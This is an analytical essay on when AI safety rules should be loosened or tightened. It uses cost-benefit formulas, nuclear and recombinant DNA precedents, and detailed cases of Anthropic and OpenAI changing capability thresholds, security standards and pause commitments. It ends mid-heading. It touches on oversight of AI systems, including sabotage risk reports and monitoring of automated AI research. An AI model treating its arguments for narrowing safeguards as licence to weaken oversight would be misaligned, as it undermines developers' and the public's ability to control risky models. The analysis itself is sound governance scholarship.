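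A rule-maker unsure of L should use the average of its possible values rather than the middle one. If the three sizes in the table are equally likely, the average is $370 billion, and the limit for loosening falls to about 0.014%. The final estimate of 0.04% is above that limit, so it does not justify removing the safeguard.

Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. Suppose the rule-maker's middle estimate is 0.04%, but it thinks that 0.004% and 0.4% are equally plausible. The average of the three is 0.148%, which is nearly high enough to justify adopting the safeguard, although the middle estimate alone would justify removing it. (If larger harms are also less likely, the rule-maker should multiply p by L separately for each case and then average the results.)

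Averaging the estimates gives a lot of weight to the most alarming one. In the last example, the 0.4% figure accounts for 90% of the average, so someone who wants to keep or remove a safeguard can get that result by including or omitting an extreme scenario. The best remedy is to investigate that scenario. If a study ruled out the 0.4% figure, the average of the other two would be 0.022%, and the rule-maker could remove the safeguard. A study that only distinguished between 0.004% and 0.04% would not help with this decision, because both are below the limit.

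### Whether loosening should need more evidence

Many people think that a rule-maker should demand more evidence to loosen a safety rule than to tighten it. The formula already has this effect when the harm is much larger than the cost of the safeguard. In the main example, the rule-maker must be more than 99.95% sure that the harm won't happen before removing the safeguard. The dispute is about whether to add a further margin, for instance by removing the safeguard only if the probability of harm falls below 0.01% instead of 0.05%.

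A catastrophe may be irreversible, whereas a company can recover from a late launch. This is a reason to use a larger L, not to add a margin. If $100 billion covers only the immediate damage and the permanent loss is worth another $100 billion, L is $200 billion and both limits halve. Adding a margin as well would count the permanent loss twice.

The value of waiting for information is a better argument, because the formula leaves it out. Suppose p is 0.08%, and ignore k. The safeguard costs $50 million and averts $40 million of expected harm, so removing it yields a net gain of $10 million. But suppose 0.08% is an average of two possibilities, with a 25% chance that the right figure is 0.2% and a 75% chance that it is 0.04%, and a study will show which is right within a year. Suppose also that the costs and benefits build up evenly over ten years.

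| Choice | Expected gain, compared with keeping the safeguard for ten years |
|---|---|
| Remove it now, permanently | $10 million |
| Wait for the study, and remove it if the figure is 0.04% | About $20 million |
| Remove it now, and restore it if the figure is 0.2% | About $21 million |

Waiting for the study is much better than removing a safeguard irreversibly. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't get them back, so it should wait even though the formula favours release. But if the developer can restore the safeguard, removing it immediately is slightly better than waiting. The argument therefore supports a margin for irreversible changes, provided somebody is doing the study. It also supports a margin when the developer could restore the safeguard in theory but is unlikely to, for example because customers would by then depend on the unrestricted model.

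Another argument is that the people who propose to loosen a rule often benefit from doing so. Their interest doesn't change the break-even probability, but it can change how strong their evidence is. The larger trial in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 0.4, which would be right if the trial had a 40% chance of looking reassuring when the danger was real and a 100% chance when it wasn't. If the developer ran three such trials and published only the most reassuring one, the ratio is 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78. The estimate then falls only from 0.1% to 0.078%, which isn't enough to justify removing the safeguard.

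This is a good reason to discount the developer's evidence, but the discount should depend on who produced the evidence and how, not on whether it supports tightening or loosening the rule. An official who would be blamed for a disaster, but not for a cure that never arrived, has an interest in tightening the rule. So does a company whose smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply with a stricter one.

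One argument against a margin is that it can keep a safeguard in place indefinitely, even when removing it would be worthwhile. Suppose the rule-maker will remove the safeguard only below 0.01%, and p is 0.02%. Keeping the safeguard costs $50 million and averts $10 million of harm. Even after paying $25 million to change the rule, the rule-maker would gain $15 million by removing it. Forgoing that gain matters little for one safeguard, but the losses add up across dozens. The margin can also make rules weaker, because a developer that knows it won't be able to remove a safeguard has a reason not to adopt it. If the prospect of being stuck with the safeguard adds $30 million to its expected cost, the limit for tightening rises from 0.15% to 0.21%, and the first finding in the example no longer justifies tightening the rule.

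Critics also point to the benefits that people lose while a safeguard is in force. These losses belong in c, but rule-makers often leave them out because the people who lose out are hard to identify. If a biology filter also cost vaccine researchers $100 million, c would be $150 million and the break-even probability 0.3%. Some of these losses are as irreversible as the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent, such as the death of a patient waiting for a delayed treatment.

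An outdated safeguard can also keep staff from working on newer threats. If the staff who maintain it could otherwise avert $20 million of expected harm from one of those threats, that $20 million also counts toward c, which raises the limit for loosening from 0.05% to 0.09%.

So a general margin against loosening is hard to defend, because it hides a judgement that the rule-maker could state openly by choosing L and c. The exception is when a change can't be reversed and useful evidence is on its way. Someone who doubts the rule-maker's honesty may still prefer a fixed margin, because a biased developer can choose convenient values of L and c as easily as it can choose convenient studies. But it would then be better to have someone else choose the values.

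### The nuclear backfit rule

In the United States, safety requirements for existing nuclear reactors are harder to tighten because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to justify each "backfit", its term for a new requirement imposed on a plant it has already approved. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found disagreement over what counted as a backfit. It wanted a more precise definition, and it wanted a designated official to approve each backfit based on a documented analysis.

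The resulting rule, *Backfitting*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers changes to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation. Such changes count as backfits whether they come from a new regulation or a new staff interpretation of an old one, so the NRC can't avoid the rule by reading an existing regulation more strictly. The NRC can require a backfit only if its analysis shows "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of the public that justifies the direct and indirect costs. The analysis may consider the risk of a radioactive release, workers' exposure, the cost of shutting the plant down, and whether the added complexity might affect safety.

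The cost test is close to the break-even formula, but the requirement of a substantial increase is a separate hurdle. A change that cost $5 million and averted $10 million of expected harm would pass the cost test, but the NRC might have to reject it as too small. This can make sense if each change has a large fixed cost, as when engineers have to shut down and modify a working reactor. But small improvements add up, and a regulator that rejects each one separately may never consider what they would achieve together. A relaxation that plants are free to ignore doesn't have to meet this requirement, because the analysis applies only to backfits the NRC seeks to impose.

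The rule exempts changes that a plant needs to comply with existing requirements and changes needed for "adequate protection" of the public. In these cases, the NRC doesn't have to show a substantial improvement and doesn't consider whether the change is worth its cost. If there are several ways to reach adequate protection, the plant can normally choose among them, and if the NRC has to choose, it may consider cost. The NRC must still document its reasons, although in an emergency it can do so afterwards.

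A further exception lets the NRC define or redefine what level of protection is adequate. This means it can change the weights it uses in the four-cell test without claiming to have new evidence. The stricter standard for tightening therefore applies only when the NRC chooses not to change the required level of protection.

To know whether the NRC weighed the cost of a change, a reader therefore has to know which category it used. A table of past NRC orders shows that the agency required reliable hardened vents, which relieve pressure inside a reactor's containment, on the ground of adequate protection. It justified a later order, for vents that would also work in a severe accident, as a substantial improvement worth its cost. For instruments to monitor spent fuel pools, it used an "administrative exemption" with a qualitative justification.

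A frontier AI rule could borrow the two levels. Protection below a stated minimum would be mandatory whatever it cost, and above the minimum, new requirements for models already in use would have to be worth their cost. But the test for a substantial increase assumes that existing plants are already adequately safe. There is no agreed standard of adequate protection from an AI model, so copying the test without the minimum would entrench whatever safeguards developers already had. AI safeguards are also often cheaper to change than reactors, since a developer can update a filter without rebuilding anything, and a lower k means that less evidence is needed to tighten or loosen a rule.

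The backfit rule may change. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months, and Power Magazine reports that a package of 17 measures proposed in July 2026 includes changes to the part of the code that contains the rule.

### The recombinant DNA guidelines

Biologists in the 1970s faced the opposite problem of deciding when to relax strict rules for a danger that nobody had observed. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different species, usually to copy it inside bacteria. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments until the hazards were better understood. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American research, issued guidelines for it in 1976.

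The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to levels of containment. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, writes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the levels ranged from an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory to one where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Many experiments also had to use bacteria so weakened that they were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The usual host was K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

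Strict rules were a reasonable choice under the formula. Nobody could rule out an epidemic, so L might have been enormous, and the main drawback was slower research. But the rules also made it harder to find out whether they were necessary, and waiting for evidence has little value if a rule prevents the studies that would produce it. *Trust in Science*, which discusses the problem of studying a danger under a precautionary ban, notes that research on recombinant DNA was itself risky because microbes can escape and multiply. In the preface to his memoir, Donald Fredrickson, the director of the NIH at the time, writes that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

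Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. This was partly because the molecular biologists who drafted them had not properly consulted experts on infection, who already knew how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic germ. The NIH had also left out any procedure for revision, and it did not issue a new version until December 1978, after two rounds of proposals, several scientific meetings and hearings, and 170 written responses to the second proposal. In the formula's terms, k was very high, and the rules did not change while the evidence against them grew.

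The new version lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), this was because the original guidelines had been found by 1978 to be unnecessarily restrictive. The most important scientific support came from a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Talbot reports that the experts there agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA couldn't make it cause disease.

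The polyoma experiments tested this kind of claim directly. Polyoma is a virus that infects mice, and Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH wanted to know whether bacteria carrying its DNA could infect them too, but they first needed a baseline. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan et al., 1979), which Rowe and Martin coauthored, reported that the virus's DNA alone was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus particles at infecting mice by injection. Even so, a thousandth of a microgram or less of the DNA was typically enough. Mice that ate at least a thousand times that amount did not become infected.

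Because such small injected doses of the DNA cause infection, a negative injection test would suggest that little or no active viral DNA was present. The feeding test checked whether living bacteria might carry the DNA into an animal's body by a route the DNA couldn't take alone. In the main experiments, the team put the viral DNA into K-12 bacteria, and mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. Some of the recombinant material did infect mice when the researchers injected it, though much less efficiently than the virus. This was good evidence that K-12 made polyoma less dangerous, but it covered only one virus, one kind of bacterium and one host species.

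In May 1977, before the experiments had produced any results, opponents sued to block them in Mack v. Califano. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued separately to stop all recombinant DNA research. In March 1978 the Mack court refused to block the study because, as Fredrickson recounts, it concluded that the NIH had taken a "hard look" at the consequences. The opponents' objection had some logic, since the experiment deliberately created the kind of organism that people feared. But blocking the study would have prevented researchers from gathering the evidence most likely to undermine the strict rules.

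The dates also limit how much of the relaxation the polyoma experiments can explain. The NIH's advisory committee proposed the weaker rules in September 1977, while the case was still undecided, and the baseline study appeared in March 1979, after the new guidelines had taken effect. The results may have reassured officials who relaxed the rules further, but they can't have prompted the original proposal. Talbot says only that risk experiments supported the changes "in part". The NIH didn't adopt a formal plan for assessing the risks until September 1979, nine months after the first major relaxation.

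Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that social interests settled the controversy while the technical problems remained unresolved. The interests she lists include governments, multinational corporations, genetic engineering firms and scientists. Fredrickson's own account contains evidence for this. Drug companies met the NIH to discuss the revision, and scientists lobbied hard against bills in Congress that would have given the rules legal force. Fredrickson and Talbot are also not neutral witnesses, because the NIH both funded the research and wrote the rules for it.

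But pressure came from both sides. Environmental groups demanded more safeguards, members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills to regulate the research, and Fredrickson says these disputes over procedure helped delay the revision. Interest groups also didn't invent the evidence about E. coli K-12, so the relaxation probably rested on both evidence and pressure. The evidence was strong enough to justify weaker rules for experiments with K-12. It was less clear for viruses and plant pathogens, where critics challenged some of the proposed containment levels and the NIH changed its proposals after further expert meetings. Pressure probably had more influence on how far and how fast the NIH relaxed the rules after that.

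The later record supports the relaxation, although it can't rule out very rare harms. By 1983, according to Talbot, scientists had made millions of recombinant DNA clones in thousands of laboratories without any demonstrated hazard. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reports that Congress's technology advisers also found the early fears largely unfounded, but warned that the techniques weren't entirely free of risk.

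The most useful change in 1978 may have been the new procedure for amendments. Anyone could propose one. The NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a public meeting, the advisory committee voted on it, and an official published the final decision. The NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months, mostly by exempting more experiments and lowering containment levels. Because each amendment took less work, the NIH could act on less evidence and loosen the rules in small steps, instead of waiting for enough evidence to justify another complete rewrite. The NIH had also broadened the advisory committee, with at least six of its 25 voting members coming from fields such as law, ethics and public health.

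LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the Asilomar conference and the committee together delayed research by two or three years at most. He considers that caution arguably prudent, given what scientists knew at the time. By about 1982 the committee had nearly finished the task the conference had given it, which shows that strict safeguards can be temporary.

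The NIH had an advantage that AI developers lack. Much of the research used the same strain of bacteria, K-12, year after year, so a finding about it in 1977 was still useful in 1982.

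## Changing a threshold or safeguard just before a model reaches it

Developers write most capability thresholds before any model comes near them, so the first model that does is usually the first real test of the wording. Developers often find then that the wording is poor. But by that point they also know how much work or delay each possible correction would cause, and they may have a launch planned. This is the hardest kind of amendment to judge, because a developer with a good reason to correct the definition also has a motive to raise the threshold so that its model stays below it.

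A threshold might cover models that "significantly help" people make a weapon. Nobody has to decide what "significantly" means while models can barely answer a biology question. Once a model would save an expert team two months on a twelve-month project, the developer has good reason to be more precise. It could define significant help as saving a tenth of the team's time, or as making the experts unnecessary. Both definitions are clearer than the old one, but the model crosses the threshold only under the first.

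An outsider learns very little from the timing of such a change, because an honest developer fixing a newly discovered flaw in the definition and a self-interested one protecting a launch would act at about the same time. Outsiders can learn more by checking which models would be allowed under the new wording.

### A security standard narrowed before a release

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on May 14, 2025, and changed one footnote. The footnote concerned the ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights from theft. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

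The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new one excludes any insider who is either sophisticated or state-compromised.

| Insider who tries to steal the weights | Old footnote | New footnote |
|---|---|---|
| An employee with ordinary skills, acting alone | Covered | Covered |
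| A sophisticated employee, acting alone | Not explicitly excluded | Excluded |
| A less sophisticated employee working for a state | Not explicitly excluded | Excluded |
| A highly sophisticated employee working for a state | Excluded | Excluded |

Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been sensible. Security staff probably don't learn what it takes to stop a skilled colleague until they try to build the protections, and when nobody can meet a standard, companies are more likely to claim falsely that they have. But many of the people who work with a frontier model's weights are presumably sophisticated, so the two new exclusions could cover a large share of the insiders best placed to steal the weights. The summary on Anthropic's updates page doesn't cite any new finding about insiders.

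Anthropic could instead have kept the old footnote, released the model under a published exception for these two groups, and set a date for closing the gap. Readers would then have known that the model's security fell short of the original standard. When Anthropic later explained version 3.0, it wrote that implementing the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible overall. That experience was with the narrower standard, so it does not show whether the company could have met the original one.

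### When a test stops giving clear answers

Before version 3.0, a model crossed the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research if it could fully automate entry-level research work. Anthropic would then have had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

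Anthropic's first response was good. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It therefore did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, without anyone having to settle whether the model had crossed it.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy, largely for reasons to do with competitors. Its threshold for AI research was close to the higher of the two old ones. The current text has no entry-level threshold, though it says that adding earlier or easier-to-measure ones may be sensible. Version 3.0 also introduced regular risk reports, which serve some of the same purposes as the old requirement. But a model that had been hard to classify was now fairly easy to classify, because it was further from the threshold.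 Subjective judgements also remained. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from automated research.

### Doubled productivity and doubled progress

In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic specified that the new research threshold meant doubled progress in AI capabilities, not doubled productivity. Anthropic said this didn't significantly change the policy's substance.

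For anyone who had read the threshold the other way, the change was large. Researchers who have ideas twice as fast still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments, so progress probably rises more slowly than productivity. Suppose that

progress = productivity^0.4

with both set to 1 before AI began to help. Doubling productivity then gives 2^0.4, or about 1.3 times the progress. To double progress, productivity has to rise to 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7 times its old level. A model that tripled productivity would be well past the threshold on one reading and well short of it on the other.

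Nobody knows the right exponent, and the gap between the two readings depends heavily on it.

| Exponent | Progress when productivity doubles | Productivity needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 times | 16 times |
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |

Anthropic had a respectable reason for its choice. The danger it describes is that AI capabilities, and the threats that come with them, develop too quickly for anyone to respond, which depends on the pace of progress rather than on how much each researcher gets done. The drawback is that faster progress takes longer to detect. Researchers may notice within days that a tool has sped up their work, but it takes several models to establish that capabilities are improving faster.

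Version 3.0 used progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead sets the threshold at double the higher of two rates, the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. If an index of capabilities normally rose by 10 points a year but once rose by 15 a year for three generations, the threshold would be 30 points a year rather than 20.

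### The chemical and biological threshold

In version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The Russian article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) compares the two wordings and calls the change a softening. The threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

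The current text is much more specific than that phrase suggests. A model crosses the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates could use it to design and deploy a weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The weapon must also be one that would require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists if the best AI models available were those of 2023.

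The two wordings give the same result for a model that can replace the specialist, but differ on one that only halves the time she needs. One argument for the new wording is that, if a shortage of specialists is what mainly prevents these attacks, a model that only helps existing specialists adds few potential attackers. Fixing the comparison at 2023 also keeps each new model from seeming harmless merely because it is compared with the one before. The argument against the new wording is that a government programme that already employs specialists may be among the most likely users of such a weapon, and the old wording covered the help a model would give it.

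This disagreement is about which attackers matter most, and in its short note Anthropic doesn't mention a finding that would settle it or name a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, at least puts the change where readers of its risk assessments will see it. The introduction covers policy changes since the previous report, with separate headings for the two revised thresholds, coverage dates, redactions, and governance and review. Anthropic then assesses models including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. It would be informative to know whether either of them crosses the weapons threshold under the old wording.

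### OpenAI's category and levels

OpenAI's first framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories, including persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed the low and medium levels and dropped the persuasion category.

OpenAI said it removed the lower levels because they had played no part in its operational decisions. The change loosened no requirement, since safeguards were required only at "High" and above, but outsiders lost an early warning. In 2024 OpenAI had rated its GPT-4o model medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories, so readers could see which danger was closest. On a scale that starts at "High", a model just below that level gets the same description as one far below it.

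The removal of persuasion is harder to defend as a tidying-up, because it replaced a limit on releasing models with a limit on how people use them. OpenAI wanted to reserve the framework for severe harms that are sudden or irreversible, and to leave persuasion to its other rules. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who founded a group to detect political deepfakes, told Fortune that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, which OpenAI hadn't denied. Under the old framework, OpenAI couldn't have released a model that still rated "High" for persuasion after safeguards. Now it can release the same model and then enforce its rules against political campaigning. If those rules work well, the public may be just as safe.

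### The research threshold in autumn 2026

Whether Anthropic had reached its threshold for AI research soon depended on how the threshold was worded. METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff between August 12 and October 29, 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the figure was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this estimate was also very uncertain.

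Staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

With the same data, the answer depends on what the threshold means.

| Reading of the threshold | Evidence from October 2026 | Crossed? |
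|---|---|---|
| AI doubles researchers' productivity | About 12 times, by their own account | Yes, even if they overstate it fivefold |
| Overall progress doubles, and AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase | 1.9 times | Too close to call |
| AI makes progress twice as fast as it would have been without AI | About 1.6 times | Probably not |

The 1.6 figure comes from METR's two estimates. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would have been 1.18 times the old rate, and 1.9 divided by 1.18 is about 1.6.

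Anthropic's models would have crossed the threshold first under the reading it ruled out in April, which also had the worst evidence. METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them, and because making one person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. If the exponent of 0.4 were right, 12 times the productivity would have produced 2.7 times the progress, and the observed 1.9 times would have required only about 5 times the productivity. The new wording made the threshold harder to reach, but also based it on something an outsider can measure.

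Even that measurement depends on technical choices, and a small one can decide whether the result is above or below 2. Anthropic's system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. In its August report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version implied 1.97. If the baseline had been 2% slower, the same figures would have given 2.01. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look too large. This is a fair argument for comparing with the fastest earlier period, as the policy now does.

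Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

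Most of the researchers involved leaned against the view that the July models had crossed the threshold. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought after reading the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it by the autumn.

Anthropic then said in a securities filing of November 2 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it declared the threshold met because of the progress it expected from future models.

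Later that month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary based on that article's headline and introduction, doesn't specify which part. That part was probably the measures for automated research, since the filing had just declared that threshold met.

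This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic reworded the threshold to avoid crossing it, since it could have pointed to the 1.9 and waited. But the threshold now commits Anthropic to less than a reader might assume. The company plans to log and analyse all its critical AI development work, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically and publish the results. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. A developer gains less by moving a threshold when crossing it would require little. The temptation to move one will be stronger wherever crossing it would delay a product, and Anthropic now has shareholders to answer to. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* puts the company's market value at $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading.

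### Checking a change against real models

A developer that wants others to trust such an amendment should classify its past and current models under both the old and new wording, and publish both sets of results. It should include unreleased models, since including them raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. If the change loosens a threshold, the pattern of results helps show whether the old definition was poor or only inconvenient.

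| Models that cross only under the old wording | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| None | The change makes no difference yet |
| Several, including older models that outside experts consider safe | The old wording was too broad |
| Only the model awaiting release | The change may be right, but it needs evidence from outside the launch |

The middle row is the strongest support a developer can have for the change. If the old wording was too broad, it should have caught some harmless models before this one. If it worked well for years and seems to have failed only with the model about to launch, either that model is unusual or the developer's standards have changed. For a safeguard, the equivalent is a list of the attackers it covers under each version, like the table of insiders above.

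The developer should also name the model that prompted the change and say when staff first noticed the flaw. If they noticed it a year earlier but nobody acted until the launch was close, the flaw alone doesn't explain the amendment.

Finally, an amendment that loosens a rule shouldn't take effect until the developer has assessed that model under the old wording and applied whatever safeguards the result requires, though one that tightens a rule can take effect at once. Suppose the safeguards cost $4 million a month and the delay lasts three months. If the new definition is right, the developer has wasted $12 million. But because the developer can't use the amendment to release this model sooner, others have much better reason to believe that it thinks the old definition was wrong.

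A delay has two weaknesses. First, a developer that releases models every few weeks always has another one coming, so it could put off every correction indefinitely or claim that each loosening was meant for a later model. Naming the model and its assessment date in the amendment mostly prevents this. Second, the old wording may be too unclear to apply. In that case, the developer can treat the model as having crossed the threshold until the new wording takes effect, much as Anthropic wrote its sabotage report for Opus 4.6 without settling whether that model had crossed the threshold.

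Over several years, outsiders can also count how many amendments loosen the rules and how many tighten them. If flawed definitions are too strict as often as they are too lax, five good-faith corrections in a row would all be loosenings only about 3% of the time. But developers may write early thresholds broadly as a precaution. If 80% of flawed definitions are too strict, five good-faith corrections in a row would all be loosenings about 33% of the time. Anthropic's record is too short and too mixed for this count to prove much. Version 2.1 added a threshold, version 2.2 narrowed a safeguard, and whether version 3.1 loosened anything depends on how one read the original sentence.

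## When the reason for change is what competitors do

Developers sometimes weaken a rule because of what other developers do. This can be a sound reason, since a filter prevents little harm if attackers can use an equally capable rival model that has no filter. But some competitor is always less careful, so a developer that can cite competitors whenever it likes can justify almost any loosening.

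### Why restraint may not be worth its cost alone

The risk to the public depends on all the developers of frontier models. If others go ahead without a safeguard, one developer's restraint prevents less harm. That developer also loses customers, and with them money for safety research and influence over policy. A commitment may therefore make sense for one developer only if the others adopt it too.

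Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and each could add a filter that costs it $30 million a year. The expected harm is $100 million a year with no filters and zero with both. If only one developer adds a filter, most attackers switch to the other model, so the filter averts only $20 million of harm. That developer also loses influence that it values at $10 million. The table shows the first developer's net gain in millions of dollars if it counts all of the expected harm.

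| | Second developer uses a filter | Second developer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First developer uses a filter | 100 − 30 = 70 | 20 − 30 − 10 = −20 |
| First developer doesn't | 20 | 0 |

The first developer should do whatever the second does. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game, because each side would use the filter if it were sure the other would too.

The result depends mainly on how much harm one filter averts alone. In this example, if that amount is more than $40 million, a developer should keep its filter whatever its rival does.

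| Situation | Harm averted by one developer alone | Net gain from acting alone | Does the argument hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can easily switch to an equally good model | $20 million | −$20 million | Yes |
| Each model is a separate danger, for example because its developer might lose control of it | $50 million | $10 million | No |
| The rival's model is much less capable | $80 million | $40 million | No |

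So the argument applies much better to a biology filter than to precautions against a developer losing control of its own model. A rival that neglects those precautions adds a second danger, but it doesn't reduce the danger from the developer's own model.

The $10 million estimate for lost influence needs the most scrutiny, because the developer makes it, nobody else can check it, and every developer can claim that the world is safer if it leads. If the developer put the figure at $100 million, no safeguard would be worth keeping unless competitors kept it too.

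The table also leaves out the chance that others will follow. If the first developer commits and the second then does the same with probability q, the expected gain is 70q − 20(1 − q), which is positive when q is above about 22%. Anthropic hoped for this effect in 2023 and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But a company gives up little by writing a framework, so we can't tell from this whether they would also have paused.

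Finally, suppose the developer counts only 30% of the harm. If its rival uses a filter, adding its own gives it a net gain of 0.3 × 100 − 30 = 0, and going without gives it 0.3 × 20 = 6. It would drop the filter even if its rival kept one, so citing the rival's conduct would be an excuse. One way to test whether a developer is making this excuse is to ask it to promise to restore the safeguard once its rivals have one too.

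### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to restrict deployment and further training if it couldn't show that its safeguards met the required standard, and to withdraw the model or delete its weights if temporary measures also failed. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so the amendment rests on a forecast of what competitors will do.

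Anthropic now separates the commitments it makes regardless of what other developers do from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help experts make novel biological weapons, it recommends that every developer protect them well enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal them. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to a wider range of uses.

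It also introduced two kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. It replaced the first goal with more detailed ones, which was sensible because launching a project is little evidence that it will work.

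Anthropic's reporting duties make it harder for the company to cite competitors vaguely. Its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models. Anthropic promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If the risk from the industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risk with that of competitors, it must describe their capabilities and safeguards, explain how these affected its decision, and list what it has done to press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees.

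An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors. Most of its promises concern "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant those past the automated-research threshold. The last row of the table follows from the appendix but isn't in it.

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that it has, or will soon have, such a model and no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
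| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| Anything else, including too little evidence | No promise to delay |

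The last row probably describes the usual case. Suppose there are five competitors, all of them careful, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. If these chances are independent, its chance of having strong evidence about all five is only 33%. One secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

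The old policy was also conditional, but the new one reverses the default. As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what a competitor is doing, the new policy therefore doesn't require safeguards that the old one would have kept in place.

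Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, published a personal explanation on the same day. He sees the appendix as a signal of intentions rather than a serious attempt to solve a coordination problem, and thinks both its benefits and drawbacks are fairly small. The appendix was still in version 3.4, which Anthropic adopted in July.

### Was competition a new reason?

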